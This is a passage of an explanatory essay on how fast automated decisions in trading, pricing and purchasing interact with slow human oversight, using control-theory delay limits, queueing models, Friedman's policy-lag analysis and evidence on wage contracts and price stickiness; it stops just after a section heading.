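# Fast automated decisions and slow human oversight in economic systems

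## The speeds of machines, people and institutions

In large parts of the economy, software now makes decisions that people check only afterwards, if at all. Programs trade shares, change shop prices and reorder stock at intervals from millionths of a second to a few hours. The people responsible for these programs take minutes at best to respond, and regulators and courts often need months or years. Economists, engineers and financial supervisors study the effects of this difference in speed, especially whether it makes an economic system less stable.

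In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) studied nine weeks of trading on the London Stock Exchange in 2015 and reported that the fastest response by a trading firm to a message from the exchange took 29 microseconds (millionths of a second). A purchasing department that reviews each supplier once a year takes about a trillion times as long to revisit a decision. Both speeds can apply to one company, whose shares are traded within microseconds while its supplier contracts are reviewed once a year.

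### Feedback, gain and delay

A feedback loop is a chain in which an action changes the conditions that prompt the next action. With a thermostat, the room cools, the heater comes on, the room warms and the heater goes off. This loop is corrective, because it shrinks the deviation from the temperature that the occupant chose. A bank run works the other way. Withdrawals weaken the bank, its weakness frightens other depositors, and they withdraw as well. A loop that enlarges a deviation in this way is amplifying. (Engineers speak of negative and positive feedback, where the words refer to the direction of the response and pass no judgement on the result.)

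How a feedback loop behaves depends largely on its gain, which is how strongly it responds to a given deviation, and its delay, which is the time between a change and the response to it. For example, a shop manager wants 100 units of a product on the shelf and finds 80. Regular restocking covers daily sales, so she orders only the missing 20. If the goods arrive the same day, the shelf is back to 100. If they take three weeks, and she orders another 20 each week because she still sees 80 on the shelf, she will have placed three orders before the first arrives. She ends up with 140 units, a surplus of 40, even though each order matched the shortage she saw.

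A lower gain would have helped her. If she had ordered only a third of the visible gap each week, the stock would have peaked at about 107. A faster supplier or a record of the goods already on order would also have helped. Control theory gives the exact conditions under which a delayed loop settles or swings ever wider. Roughly, the longer the delay, the gentler the response has to be for the loop to settle.

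### How an electronic market works

The fastest decision loops in the economy are on stock and futures exchanges. People on trading floors and at desks handled most transactions as recently as the 1990s and early 2000s, but almost all of this trading is now electronic.

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody on the other side meets that price, the order waits in the book. A market order trades immediately against orders in the book. The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the difference between them. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) explains that most exchanges fill the orders with the best price first and, among orders at the same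 price, the earliest first. Ranking orders by arrival time makes speed financially valuable to traders.

A limit order may get a better price than a market order, but it may never trade. Traders cancel many limit orders before anyone fills them. *KANFormer for Predicting Fill Probabilities via Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books* (2025) treats the time an order waits as dependent on its place in the queue, the flow of new orders and overall market activity.

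Suppose the sell side of an order book holds 100 shares at £10.01, 200 at £10.02 and 500 at £10.10. A trader who wants 400 shares immediately takes everything at the first two prices and 100 shares at the third. She pays just under £10.04 a share on average, and the ask rises by nine pence. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far, and here she could buy only 300 shares before the price jumped. Market makers supply liquidity by continuously offering both to buy and to sell, hoping to earn the spread. If they withdraw their offers when prices start to fall, the next sale moves the price further, and more of them may withdraw. Whether this amplifying loop took hold is the central question in the case histories of market crashes.

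When news changes the value of a share, market makers' posted prices are briefly out of date, and a faster trader can trade at those prices before the market makers cancel them. Aquilina and colleagues could count these races because they had the exchange's complete message records, including failed attempts. An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK-listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that arrived first lost because of small random differences inside the exchange's machines. All the races in an average FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day, but about 22 per cent of the index's trading volume took place in races.

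In algorithmic trading, software decides when, at what price or in what quantity to send orders. Some of it is slow, such as spreading a pension fund's large purchase over an afternoon. High-frequency trading is the fast part, in which programs react in milliseconds (thousandths of a second) or less and hold positions briefly. The US Congressional Research Service noted in *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), and again in *High Frequency Trading* (2016), that the term had no precise legal definition, so estimates of how much trading is high-frequency may not count the same firms.

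Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, concluded in the *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) that algorithmic trading had improved liquidity and many other measures of market quality under normal conditions. They added that some studies suggest certain types of algorithmic trading may make periods of stress worse. Average market quality on ordinary days is therefore little guide to how markets will perform on the rare days of stress.

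### From microseconds to years

An order passes through several machines at an exchange. A gateway checks it, a sequencer puts it in line with the others, and a matching engine compares it with the book and sends out the result. The matching engine processes messages for any one share strictly one at a time. In London in 2015, the median time from a message's arrival to the exchange's answer was about 150 microseconds. Adding the 29 microseconds that the fastest firm needed to react gives roughly 180 microseconds. Aquilina and colleagues call this sum the information horizon and use it to tell races from replies, since a message that follows another by less than this cannot be a response to it. It is also the shortest possible time for one round of the loop, in which one firm acts, the market changes and a second firm responds. A person needs about a fifth of a second just to press a button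 when a light comes on, which is long enough for more than a thousand such rounds.

Machines have become faster since. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, reported a median time from request to response of 52 microseconds in *Insights into trading system dynamics* (2018). The 2025 edition reports that in the most active products on Eurex, the group's derivatives exchange, about ten trading firms responded to a market update in under 2,830 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The exchange's own equipment accounts for at least 2,787 of those nanoseconds. The London and German figures were measured at different points, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of progress.

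At these speeds, some firms start sending an order before they have received the whole market update they are responding to. The price and quantity can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after the update's first bit, and the fastest firms begin transmitting at that first bit. If the rest of the update is of no interest, they change the order's address while it is still leaving their equipment, and it goes to a dead end that Eurex set up for this purpose in July 2020. Before then, these speculative messages put a heavy load on the trading system.

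The delay in a fast market varies. In a sudden burst of activity, messages reach the exchange faster than it can match them. According to Deutsche Börse, the entrance to a gateway can take in about 8,000 messages per millisecond, but the exchange can match only about 300. Queues form, and traders wait longer to place or withdraw an order. The exchange describes this as a risk. The longer waits come when many traders most want to withdraw their orders. Aquilina and colleagues mention that such backlogs may have contributed to the sharp swing in US government bond prices on 15 October 2014.

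Law and exchange rules set several of the longer intervals. US exchanges stop trading in a single share for five minutes, or in the whole market for fifteen, after a large enough move. Since May 2024, an SEC rule has allowed one business day for settlement, when the buyer's money and the seller's shares change hands. EU law still allows two. The EU's 2014 procurement directive gives bidders for a large public contract in an ordinary open competition at least 30 to 35 days before evaluation begins. Human reaction times, shop prices and the length of wage agreements are not set by such rules and differ a good deal between people, products and countries, so the table gives rough orders of magnitude for them.

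| Event | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A program reacts to a market message, for instance by updating a quote | 29 microseconds at the fastest (London, 2015); under 2.83 microseconds (Eurex, 2025) | Aquilina and colleagues; Deutsche Börse |
| An exchange processes an order and replies | About 150 microseconds (London, 2015); 52 microseconds (Deutsche Börse, 2018) | Aquilina and colleagues; Deutsche Börse |
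| A person reacts to a simple signal | 0.2 to 0.25 seconds | Rough general figure |
| A trading halt | 5 minutes (one share); 15 minutes (whole market) | US exchange rules |
| Settlement of a share trade | 1 business day (US); 2 (EU) | SEC rule; EU law |
| A shop changes a price | Days to months by hand; minutes to hours with repricing software | Rough general figure |
| Employer and staff renegotiate a wage contract | 1 to 3 years | Rough general figure |
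| A public body buys by open competition | At least 30 to 35 days for bids alone, often many months in all | EU procurement directive; the total is a rough figure |

A single business may depend on the processes in most of these rows at once. A retailer's software can cut a price within the hour in response to a competitor, while the wages and supply contracts behind that price stay the same until next year.

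### Designed and incidental buffers

A time buffer is any interval that gives people time to act before an automated process continues. Some buffers are deliberate. Exchanges introduced trading halts to give traders time to reassess, and EU law requires public bodies to wait at least ten days between choosing a winning bidder and signing the contract, so that losing bidders can object.

Some deliberate delays are not buffers in this sense, because they only protect slower machines from faster ones and are too short for a person to intervene. Several exchanges have proposed speed bumps, which briefly delay certain orders. Economists have also proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval and matches them together, so that a lead of a few microseconds gives no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that designs which end the races would lower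 investors' cost of liquidity by 17 per cent.

Other buffers are incidental. A market closes overnight because its staff go home, and a supplier's lead time (the time between placing an order and receiving the goods) depends on the speed of a lorry. An employee has to walk along the shelves to change paper price labels, and may notice a misplaced decimal point. Nobody introduced these delays as safeguards, so nobody is responsible for keeping them. A firm that switches to electronic labels will count the labour hours it saves, but is much less likely to count the lost chance of catching the error.

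Not every such interval is worth keeping. A longer gap between a trade and its settlement gives firms more time to find errors, but it also gives the other side more time to go bankrupt. US regulators shortened the gap largely because of the bankruptcy risk.

### People in the loop and on the loop

The value of a buffer depends on the person's role. A human in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect, as when a manager signs every purchase order. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and may intervene, for example with a kill switch, which cancels the system's orders and stops it from acting.

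No one can approve individual orders in a market where a round takes 180 microseconds, unless the trading firm gives up the speed it has paid for. A person on the loop can stop a trading program, but only after it has run for seconds or minutes, and the damage depends on how much it can do in that time. Much of the control in fast markets therefore consists of limits that people set beforehand and machines enforce. Exchange gateways, for example, check orders for risk before they reach the matching engine. These checks are fast enough, but they cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated.

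Purchasing is slow enough for a person to approve each order, at least formally. If software proposes four hundred orders a day and one employee has to approve them all, she has about a minute for each, and her approval may add delay without much judgement. Experiments can test whether people in that position notice mistakes.

The slowness of the annual supplier review can also help or harm the firm. If the price of steel jumps on a rumour in March and falls back in April, a department that looks only in December does not react, which keeps the firm from joining an amplifying loop. But if a supplier begins to fail in March, the same department finds out nine months late, and the long interval delays a corrective loop.

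Donella Meadows, the American systems analyst, argued in *Leverage Points* that delays are often hard to change, so there is more to gain from slowing a system down until prices and technologies can keep up than from wishing the delays away. That is plausible where growth outruns correction, but it helps little for the buyer with the failing supplier. A trading halt could help or harm, since it gives frightened sellers time to think but also keeps out buyers who might have steadied the price. The evidence therefore has to show when slowness protects and when it only makes the correction late.

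## Theory: what delay does to a feedback loop

In a corrective feedback loop, a delayed response can push the system past its target. In an amplifying loop, a delay between rounds slows the growth, which gives people more time to step in. A few short equations describe both effects and show how much delay a loop of a given speed can tolerate.

### Corrective loops

Suppose a firm's software keeps its holding of a foreign currency near a target. Another department checks the figures before releasing them, so the software always works from a reading that is a few minutes old. If x is the deviation from the target, d the age of the reading and k the gain, the simplest model is

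x'(t) = -k x(t - d)

The left side is the rate at which the deviation is changing now. The right side is a response in the opposite direction, proportional to the deviation d minutes ago. At a gain of 0.5 per minute, the software sells at a rate of half the reported excess per minute.

Without delay, the deviation would shrink smoothly to zero, however high the gain. With delay, the outcome depends on the product of k and d. Berezansky and Braverman (2016), in *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a non-delay term*, state that the deviation dies away if and only if this product is below π/2, or about 1.57. Below 1/e, about 0.37, it does so without swinging back and forth. Between those values, the holding overshoots its target, but by less each time. Above π/2, each swing is larger than the one before.

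The π/2 comes from how late the correction arrives. Exactly at the limit, the deviation swings in a steady wave whose full cycle lasts four times the delay, so the correction is a quarter of a cycle late. It is strongest just as the holding passes through its target, and it carries the holding equally far out on the other side.

| Gain | No swings if the delay is below | Settles if the delay is below |
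|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per minute | 44 seconds | 3.1 minutes |
| 5 per minute | 4.4 seconds | 19 seconds |

If the department takes two minutes to check its figures, the slower software is safe. The product is 1, and the swings shrink by about a quarter every two minutes. Suppose the firm then installs software that trades ten times as fast, while the check still takes two minutes. The product rises to 10 and the swings roughly quadruple every two minutes, so the same delay now destabilises the loop. The faster software would not have had this effect if the firm had also cut the checking time to 12 seconds. The product would still be 1, and the loop would go through the same movements as before in a tenth of the time.

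The shop manager who reordered the whole visible gap each week, with deliveries three weeks away, had a product of about 3. Ordering a third of the gap would have brought it down to 1. (The match is approximate, because she orders in weekly steps and cannot send goods back.)

Many institutions take a reading, act on it until the next review, and then take another. For this case, Berezansky and Braverman's example gives a limit of 2 on the gain times the interval between reviews, above which deviations from the target grow. From one review to the next, the deviation is multiplied by 1 minus that product. If the product is 1, the deviation is gone by the next review. If it is 1.5, half the deviation remains, on the other side of the target. If it is 2.5, the deviation also crosses the target but is one and a half times as large, and it keeps growing with each review.

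Adding a second, faster corrector can make a stable loop unstable. In another of their examples, Berezansky and Braverman start from a periodic loop with a product of 1.8, which settles by itself because each deviation is four-fifths the size of the last. They then add an immediate correction that works only during the first quarter or so of each period and removes the deviation entirely. The slow corrector still acts on the reading from the start of the period, so it keeps correcting for the other three-quarters, after the deviation has gone. Each deviation is now about 34 per cent larger than the last. A firm could create this problem if a program fixes a shortage minutes after the morning stock report while the purchasing office works from the same report all day.

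Steady self-correction is more reliable. Bernard and Crauste (2014), in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, restate a theorem by the mathematician Hayes for a system that also returns to its target by itself, at a rate a. If a is at least as large as the gain of the delayed response, no delay can destabilise the system. If a is smaller, the longest tolerable delay is

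arccos(-a/k) / √(k² - a²)

With a self-correction rate a of 0.4 per minute and a gain of 0.5, the tolerable delay rises from 3.1 minutes to 8.3. At a gain of 5, the same self-correction adds only about a second to the tolerable delay of 19 seconds. Self-correction therefore helps a good deal when the overseer responds slowly and gently, but hardly at all when the response is fast and forceful.

Real responses often draw on information of different ages. Bernard and Crauste prove that a feedback loop with such a mixture of delays is stable whenever it would be stable with a single delay equal to their average, provided that very long delays are rare enough. So for a fixed mixture of this kind, using the average delay in the simple formula gives a conservative limit for stability.

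### Amplifying loops

If a deviation doubles every D minutes and the overseer needs T minutes to act, the deviation grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) before the overseer acts. With an overseer who needs five minutes, a deviation that doubles every five minutes reaches twice its original size, while one that doubles every ten seconds doubles thirty times and reaches about 1.07 billion times its original size.

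No real deviation grows a billionfold, because the system hits a limit first. A trading error of £1,000 that doubles every ten seconds uses up a firm's £10 million of capital in about two and a quarter minutes, so the firm is insolvent before the overseer arrives. If the error doubled every five minutes, the same loss would take 66 minutes, and the overseer would have time to act several times. When doubling is fast, the damage depends on which limit stops the growth, and hardly at all on whether the overseer needs four minutes or five. A preset cap of £50,000 on the firm's exposure would stop the error after 56 seconds. Without such a cap, growth may end only when the capital is gone or no buyers are left in the order book.

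Delay inside the amplifying loop helps the overseer. If each round of the fast process has to wait a minute before it can influence the next, the doubling time lengthens from ten seconds to about 34, and growth over five minutes falls from a billionfold to a few hundredfold. A time buffer such as an overnight closure can protect a market in this way even if nobody uses the time to think.

An overseer may also counter the growth without stopping the process, as a central bank does when it buys a falling currency. Hayes's formula covers this case when a is negative, and implies that a response proportional to the deviation can contain the growth only if the delay is below about 1.44 doubling times. That limit is 14 seconds for a process that doubles every ten seconds and 7.2 minutes for one that doubles every five minutes. No gain can make up for a longer delay. In the second case, an overseer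 with a five-minute delay can succeed, but only with a gain between about 0.14 and 0.23 per minute. A weaker response fails to contain the growth, and a stronger one causes widening swings. A kill switch or a trading halt avoids this narrow range because it breaks the loop.

### Slow layers over fast ones

These limits are less alarming because most slow institutions do not have to correct every fast process under them. For example, a retailer's directors set a margin once a quarter, and the pricing software sets prices within it all day.

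*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) gives the classic account of why this can work. It studies nearly decomposable systems, which consist of groups with strong internal links and weak links to each other. In the short run, each group settles almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run, each group behaves like a single variable, and only the weak links between groups matter.

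For instance, stallholders in one town's market might halve the price differences among themselves every ten minutes, while traders with lorries take a week to halve the price difference between two towns. After an hour, less than 2 per cent of a price difference within the town remains, but the gap between the towns has barely changed. An inspector who comes once a week can treat each town as having one price and doesn't need to know how the stallholders arrived at it.

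A slow layer can therefore steer a fast one if the fast one settles by itself between interventions. If settling takes as long as the time between reviews, the overseer is still correcting the lingering effects of her last decision. If the fast layer amplifies deviations, they grow between reviews as they did in the previous section's ten-second example.

The separation is an approximation. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) related its accuracy to the strength of the links between groups, so new links can undermine an arrangement that used to work. If the two towns' stallholders start using the same repricing software, a mistake in one town can reach the other within minutes, and the weekly inspector can no longer treat the towns separately.

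Programs that learn may also fail to settle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what may go wrong when AI agents interact, gives the example of Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action is worth. Under modest conditions, a single Q-learning program settles on the best policy, but several with partly conflicting interests can cycle without ever settling. The survey also cites models from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps, in which a few fast elements produce a dramatic shift in a mostly slow system. Hammond and colleagues caution that it is not always clear how closely such models fit real events.

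### When a late correction adds to the swings

Economists studied the problem of late correction long before software traded shares. Governments that try to smooth the business cycle act on old figures, and their measures take months to work. In *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability* (1953, reprinted 1966), Milton Friedman set out the conditions under which such a policy makes the economy less stable. He compared the variance of income (its average squared distance from the mean) with and without the policy. Forder and Monnery, in *Why did Milton Friedman win the Nobel Prize?*, consider this analysis his most important contribution on stabilisation policy.

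Let X be income as it would have been without the policy and Y the amount that the policy adds or takes away. The standard deviations σX and σY (the square roots of the variances) measure how much each fluctuates, and r is the correlation between them. Then

variance of (X + Y) = σX² + σY² + 2 r σX σY

The policy steadies income only if the last term is negative and larger in magnitude than σY², which means that r must be below -σY/(2σX). A policy whose effects fluctuate as much as the economy needs a correlation below -0.5. A policy with effects unrelated to the cycle makes income less stable, because it adds its own variance without offsetting any. Bordo and Schwartz (1983), in *The Importance of Stable Money*, likewise say that both the timing and the size of the action have to match the disturbance.

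To see the effect of delay, suppose income follows a regular sixty-month cycle with a standard deviation of 4 per cent, and a policy has an equal and opposite effect that arrives late. The table shows the resulting standard deviation of income.

| Lag | Correlation | Full-size correction | Half-size correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | -1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | -0.81 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 12 months | -0.31 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
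| 15 months | 0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

The full-size correction does harm once the lag exceeds ten months, a sixth of the cycle. A half-size correction helps up to a lag of about twelve and a half months. Even a very small correction stops helping at fifteen months, a quarter of the cycle, which is also the limit for the delayed loop. Only the ratio of lag to cycle matters, so a trader who responds twelve seconds late to a sixty-second swing is in the same position as the government that responds twelve months late to a sixty-month one.

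In 1948, Friedman divided the lag into three parts: the time it takes to recognise that action is necessary, the time it takes to act, and the time before the action has an effect (quoted in Palley, 2014, *Milton Friedman's economics and political economy*). An engineer watching a trading program faces the same sequence on a shorter timescale, since she has to notice the alarm, decide what it means and wait for the cancelled orders to clear. If the lags in policy were constant, a policymaker could allow for them by acting on a forecast. According to Bordo and Schwartz, Friedman thought that they were long and variable, and that nobody knew enough about them to fine-tune the economy. He concluded that the central bank should let the quantity of money grow at a steady rate.

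The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Bordo and Schwartz, who favoured a rule, report Friedman's finding that steady money growth would have done better than actual policy between the world wars. Most studies of the period from the Second World War to the mid-1960s found the opposite. A simulation covering nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s again favoured the rule. Friedman's variance condition is arithmetic and holds in all of these periods. Whether a given policy meets it depends on the lags and the policymaker's skill at the time.

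*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) traces the case against feedback policy to static models, in which a deviation disappears by the next period whatever the government does. Intervening in such a model can only create a deviation where there would have been none. But if 90 per cent of a deviation carries over from each period to the next, 59 per cent of it remains after five periods without a response. A response that cuts the carry-over to 50 per cent leaves 3 per cent. If deviations grow, leaving them alone is the worst choice. Before deciding whether to intervene, an overseer of software likewise has to ask how much of today's deviation will remain at the next review.

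Palley, a critic of Friedman, agrees that lags are a reason to use automatic stabilisers, where possible, instead of new decisions. Taxes that fall when incomes fall, for example, respond without waiting for anyone to recognise a recession. The preset limits at an exchange's gateway have the same advantage.

### Oversight as a queue

So far the overseer's delay has been constant. When people have to review software's output, the delay depends on how much output there is.

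In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and the length of each review varies randomly around an average. If she completes an average of 20 reviews an hour and A cases arrive an hour, the mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(20 - A) hours. That is six minutes at 10 cases an hour, 30 minutes at 18, and an hour at 19, so the last increase, of less than 6 per cent, doubles the delay. Above 20 cases an hour, the backlog grows without limit. At 25 an hour, about 40 cases are waiting at the end of an eight-hour day, and clearing them takes another two hours.

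The delays are long even below 20 cases an hour because cases come in bunches. A reviewer who is busy 95 per cent of the time has hardly any spare time to clear one bunch before the next comes. At 19 cases an hour, adding a second reviewer who shares the queue cuts the mean time from an hour to just under four minutes. Each reviewer would then be idle more than half the time, so a manager who looks only at labour costs may well remove one.

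The queue also makes the delay in the earlier formulas depend on the number of automated decisions. If a firm doubles the output of its purchasing software from 9.5 proposals an hour to 19, the reviewer's delay rises from under six minutes to an hour. A corrective loop that worked with the shorter delay may not work with the longer one. An error that doubles every ten minutes would grow 64-fold before the reviewer reached it, whereas with the shorter delay it would not have doubled even once.

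*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around this kind of shortage. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) It compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automation, but verification depends on human time and experience, which limit how far its cost can fall. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and "human verification bandwidth" becomes the economy's scarce input.

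They use the two costs to explain why AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds. The danger is greatest for tasks that are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. A firm that uses unchecked output for these tasks keeps the gain while others bear part of the risk, so each firm may find it profitable to go ahead even if firms as a group would be better off with more checking. The supply of reviewers may also shrink, because firms automate the junior work that used to give people the experience to judge senior work.

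This argument is theoretical, and much of it depends on the assumption that verification will keep requiring human time. Software could do the checking instead, though Catalini and colleagues argue that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the AI they check and so create false confidence. That objection is strong where both rely on similar models or data, but weaker for simple fixed rules, such as a cap on order size, which a machine can enforce easily and without judgement. The queue adds to their comparison of costs by showing that verification becomes slow well before it becomes impossible. A firm whose reviewers can just about keep up on average already has a long delay.

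### What the equations leave out

Nearly all of these models are linear, so doubling the deviation doubles the response. Real responses have limits and thresholds. A firm cannot sell more than it owns or can borrow, so a corrective loop beyond the π/2 limit usually settles into a cycle of fixed size instead of swinging ever wider. Market makers may tolerate small losses for hours and then all withdraw at once, so a loop that is stable for small disturbances can become unstable for large ones.

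The equations also assume that the decision-maker responds only to the old reading. A person who keeps track of her earlier actions that have not yet taken effect can do much better, and failure to do this is a common explanation for over-ordering when deliveries are late. Traders who expect a halt or a central bank purchase may act before it comes, which changes the process the overseer is trying to correct. No one records a market's gain, which depends on how many firms are active and how similar their programs are, and can change within minutes.

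Many programs adapting to one another can produce more complicated behaviour. Hammond and colleagues describe chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to entirely different outcomes, and abrupt changes of behaviour after a small change in conditions. In some models of learning programs, chaos becomes the norm as the number of programs rises. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in the most advanced AI systems at the time, and most of the research they cite used small, abstract games with simple programs.

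They nevertheless expect more instability as fast AI agents spread, because competition pushes firms towards systems that act much faster than the people who oversee them. Their leading example is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. The delayed-loop condition supports this expectation where the agents speed up but the people or data in the loop do not. It gives no reason to expect more instability where the whole loop speeds up together and remains corrective. Their suggested remedies include enforced pauses, a return to earlier strategies when a system leaves set bounds, and limits on how often and how far programs may update what they have learned. Smaller updates lower the gain. A pause slows an amplifying loop, but it also adds delay to any corrective loop that passes through the same market.

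## Economic models and price records: slow prices and long contracts

Economists have studied wages and shop prices more closely than most other slow parts of an economy. A worker's wage may stay the same for a year while the market price of what she makes moves every day. Economists disagree about whether this slowness makes recessions worse or milder, because a falling price can act through either kind of loop described above, correcting a slump or amplifying it.

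### Overlapping wage contracts

Unemployment often stays high for longer than the year or so that a typical wage agreement lasts. Taylor (1980), in *Aggregate Dynamics and Staggered Contracts*, attributed this to overlapping agreements. Suppose each agreement lasts a year and a quarter of the workforce renegotiates every three months. Negotiators consider the wages in earlier contracts that are still in force, and the wages they expect others to agree before their own contract ends. The longer a contract overlaps with theirs, the more it affects the wage they agree. In Taylor's equation, last quarter's settlement has a weight of 25 per cent, the one before it 17 per cent and the one before that 8 per cent. The settlements expected in the next three quarters have the same weights in the same order. Expected demand for labour also affects the wage.

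A mistake in a wage contract can therefore keep affecting prices after the contract ends. Taylor gives an example with two-period contracts, in which half the workforce negotiates wages that are 10 per cent too high. Prices follow average wages, and the central bank lets output fall by half a per cent for each per cent that prices are too high. Prices are 5 per cent too high in the first period and about 8 per cent too high in the second, because the other half of the workforce partly follows the first. They are still about 2 per cent too high in the fifth period, three periods after the first contract ended. Output is 2.5 per cent below normal in the first period and about 4 per cent below in the second, and then recovers slowly.

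Taylor compared this pattern with US unemployment among men aged 20 and over from 1954 to 1976. Contracts of three or four quarters produced about as much persistence as there was in the real figures, and contracts of two quarters produced too little. The match depends partly on the values he assumed for the other parameters.

Companies base prices on wages and on one another's prices, and workers base wage claims on prices. Olivier Blanchard points out that wages and prices would adjust instantly if everyone reset them continuously. When decisions are staggered, each group adjusts only part of the way because the others have not adjusted yet.

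### Random repricing

Guillermo Calvo proposed a simpler model in 1983. In each period, every firm has the same chance of changing its price, however long ago it last did so. If theta is the probability that a price stays the same for one more period, then

mean life of a price = 1/(1 - theta)

At a theta of 0.75 a quarter, a price lasts four quarters on average, but about 58 per cent of new prices change within three quarters and 10 per cent last longer than two years. If a shopper picks a price at random on a given day, it will last seven quarters on average from start to finish. This is because a price that lasts two years is on the shelf for eight times as many days as one that lasts a quarter, so she is more likely to pick it.

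Economists like Calvo's model because they do not have to track when each firm last changed its price. Golosov and Lucas (2007), in *Menu Costs and Phillips Curves*, object that Calvo's firms choose the size of a price change but not its timing, which is random. In their model, a firm can reprice at any time but must pay a fixed "menu cost" each time. The firms whose prices are furthest out of line therefore reprice first and make the largest changes. As a result, the general price level catches up with a shock much sooner than in Calvo's model, even if the same number of firms reprice each month.

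### How long prices last

Until 2004, most economists believed that prices changed about once a year. *Some Evidence on the Importance of Sticky Prices* (Bils and Klenow, 2004) then used a US Bureau of Labor Statistics table of the average frequency of price changes in some 350 categories of goods and services, covering about 70 per cent of consumer spending in 1995–1997. In the median category, 21 per cent of prices changed each month, which implies that a price lasted 4.3 months. Hope and Mills, in slides on the article, give a figure of 5.5 months when temporary sales are excluded.

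*Five Facts about Prices* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2008) uses the individual prices behind the US consumer price index from 1988 to 2005. Every month or two, the bureau's staff record the price of a specific item, such as a two-litre bottle of Diet Coke in one New York supermarket, and note whether it is on sale. With sales included, the median price lasted about four and a half months, close to the earlier figure. With sales excluded, it lasted between 8 and 11 months, depending on the period and on how one fills the gaps while an item is on sale or out of stock.

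How a study treats sales matters because most prices return to their old level after a sale. A shop that cuts the price of a coat for two weeks in January has changed the price twice but may not have reconsidered it. Martín Uribe raises a similar doubt about models that treat every change as a fresh decision. A firm may just add last year's inflation to its price, which looks the same in the records as a proper review.

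The records support each model in part. Nakamura and Steinsson found that, after the first few months, a regular price's chance of changing stays about the same as it ages, which is what Calvo assumed. For services and producer prices, though, the chance of a change peaks sharply at twelve months, which looks more like Taylor's contracts. Klenow and Kryvtsov (2008), who used the same consumer data up to 2004, found that neither model fitted all the facts.

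Some sectors of the economy change prices far less often than others. From 1998 to 2005, producers of crude materials changed 98.9 per cent of their prices each month, while producers of finished goods changed 10.8 per cent. Many of these producers sell under long-term contracts, so an unchanged price may reflect a promise to a customer. The slow sectors also have a disproportionate influence on how strongly monetary policy affects output. In Nakamura and Steinsson's multi-sector model, the effect was three times as strong as in a one-sector model with the same average frequency of price changes.

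Shops in the United States have since begun to change their prices more often. *More Amazon Effects* (Cavallo, 2018) used daily prices collected by software from the websites of large retailers with both physical and online shops. The average life of a regular price fell from 6.5 months in 2008–2010 to 3.7 months in 2014–2017.

| Record | Period | Sales | Life of a price (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
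| Bils and Klenow | 1995–1997 | Included | 4.3 (median) |
| Nakamura and Steinsson | 1988–1997 | Included | 4.4 (median) |
| Nakamura and Steinsson | 1998–2005 | Included | 4.6 (median) |
| Nakamura and Steinsson | 1988–1997 | Excluded | 7.9–8.5 (median) |
| Nakamura and Steinsson | 1998–2005 | Excluded | 9.6–11.0 (median) |
| Cavallo | 2008–2010 | Excluded | 6.5 (mean) |
| Cavallo | 2014–2017 | Excluded | 3.7 (mean) |

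The last two rows cover different shops and use a different kind of average than the earlier rows, so the drop from 9.6 months or more to 6.5 may not reflect a real change. The fall from 6.5 to 3.7 is more reliable because Cavallo used the same method throughout. This fall was largest where online shops had gained most. The time a price lasted fell from 13.1 months to 5.5 in recreation and electronics, and from 14.2 to 5.9 in furnishings and household goods. It stayed at 6.4 months in food, which few people bought online.

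To test the connection with online competition, Cavallo used a program to search Amazon for the descriptions of nearly 50,000 products from Walmart's website. The prices of products it found lasted about 20 per cent less time than those of the others. Products that are easy to find on Amazon may differ in other ways too, so the test does not prove that competition was the cause. Cavallo thinks that automated pricing and the constant monitoring of competitors explain much of the change. His data on how long prices last end in 2017 and his Walmart data in 2018, so neither covers the repricing software and electronic shelf labels that shops have installed since.

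Faster repricing also changes how shocks spread. Cavallo found that the prices of Walmart products with an Amazon competitor responded more strongly in the short run to changes in fuel prices and exchange rates.

### The case for flexible prices

In the standard account, a fall in spending reduces output when prices are slow to adjust. If customers have 5 per cent less to spend and every price and wage also falls by 5 per cent, they can buy as much as before and nobody needs to lose a job. If prices and wages do not change, firms sell 5 per cent less and lay off workers.

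Slow prices also misdirect production when sellers change them at different times. Suppose two equally efficient bakers charge £2 a loaf and flour becomes more expensive. One raises his price to £2.20 this week, but the other still charges £2 because he has already printed his price list for the season. Their prices now differ only because of when each baker last changed his list. Customers still move to the second baker, who works overtime at a poor margin while the first has idle ovens.

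Taylor's model supports this view. When he made wages respond more strongly to the demand for labour, output varied less for any given variability of prices. But in his model a lower price level always raises demand, and he left out what people do when they expect prices to keep falling.

### How falling prices can deepen a slump

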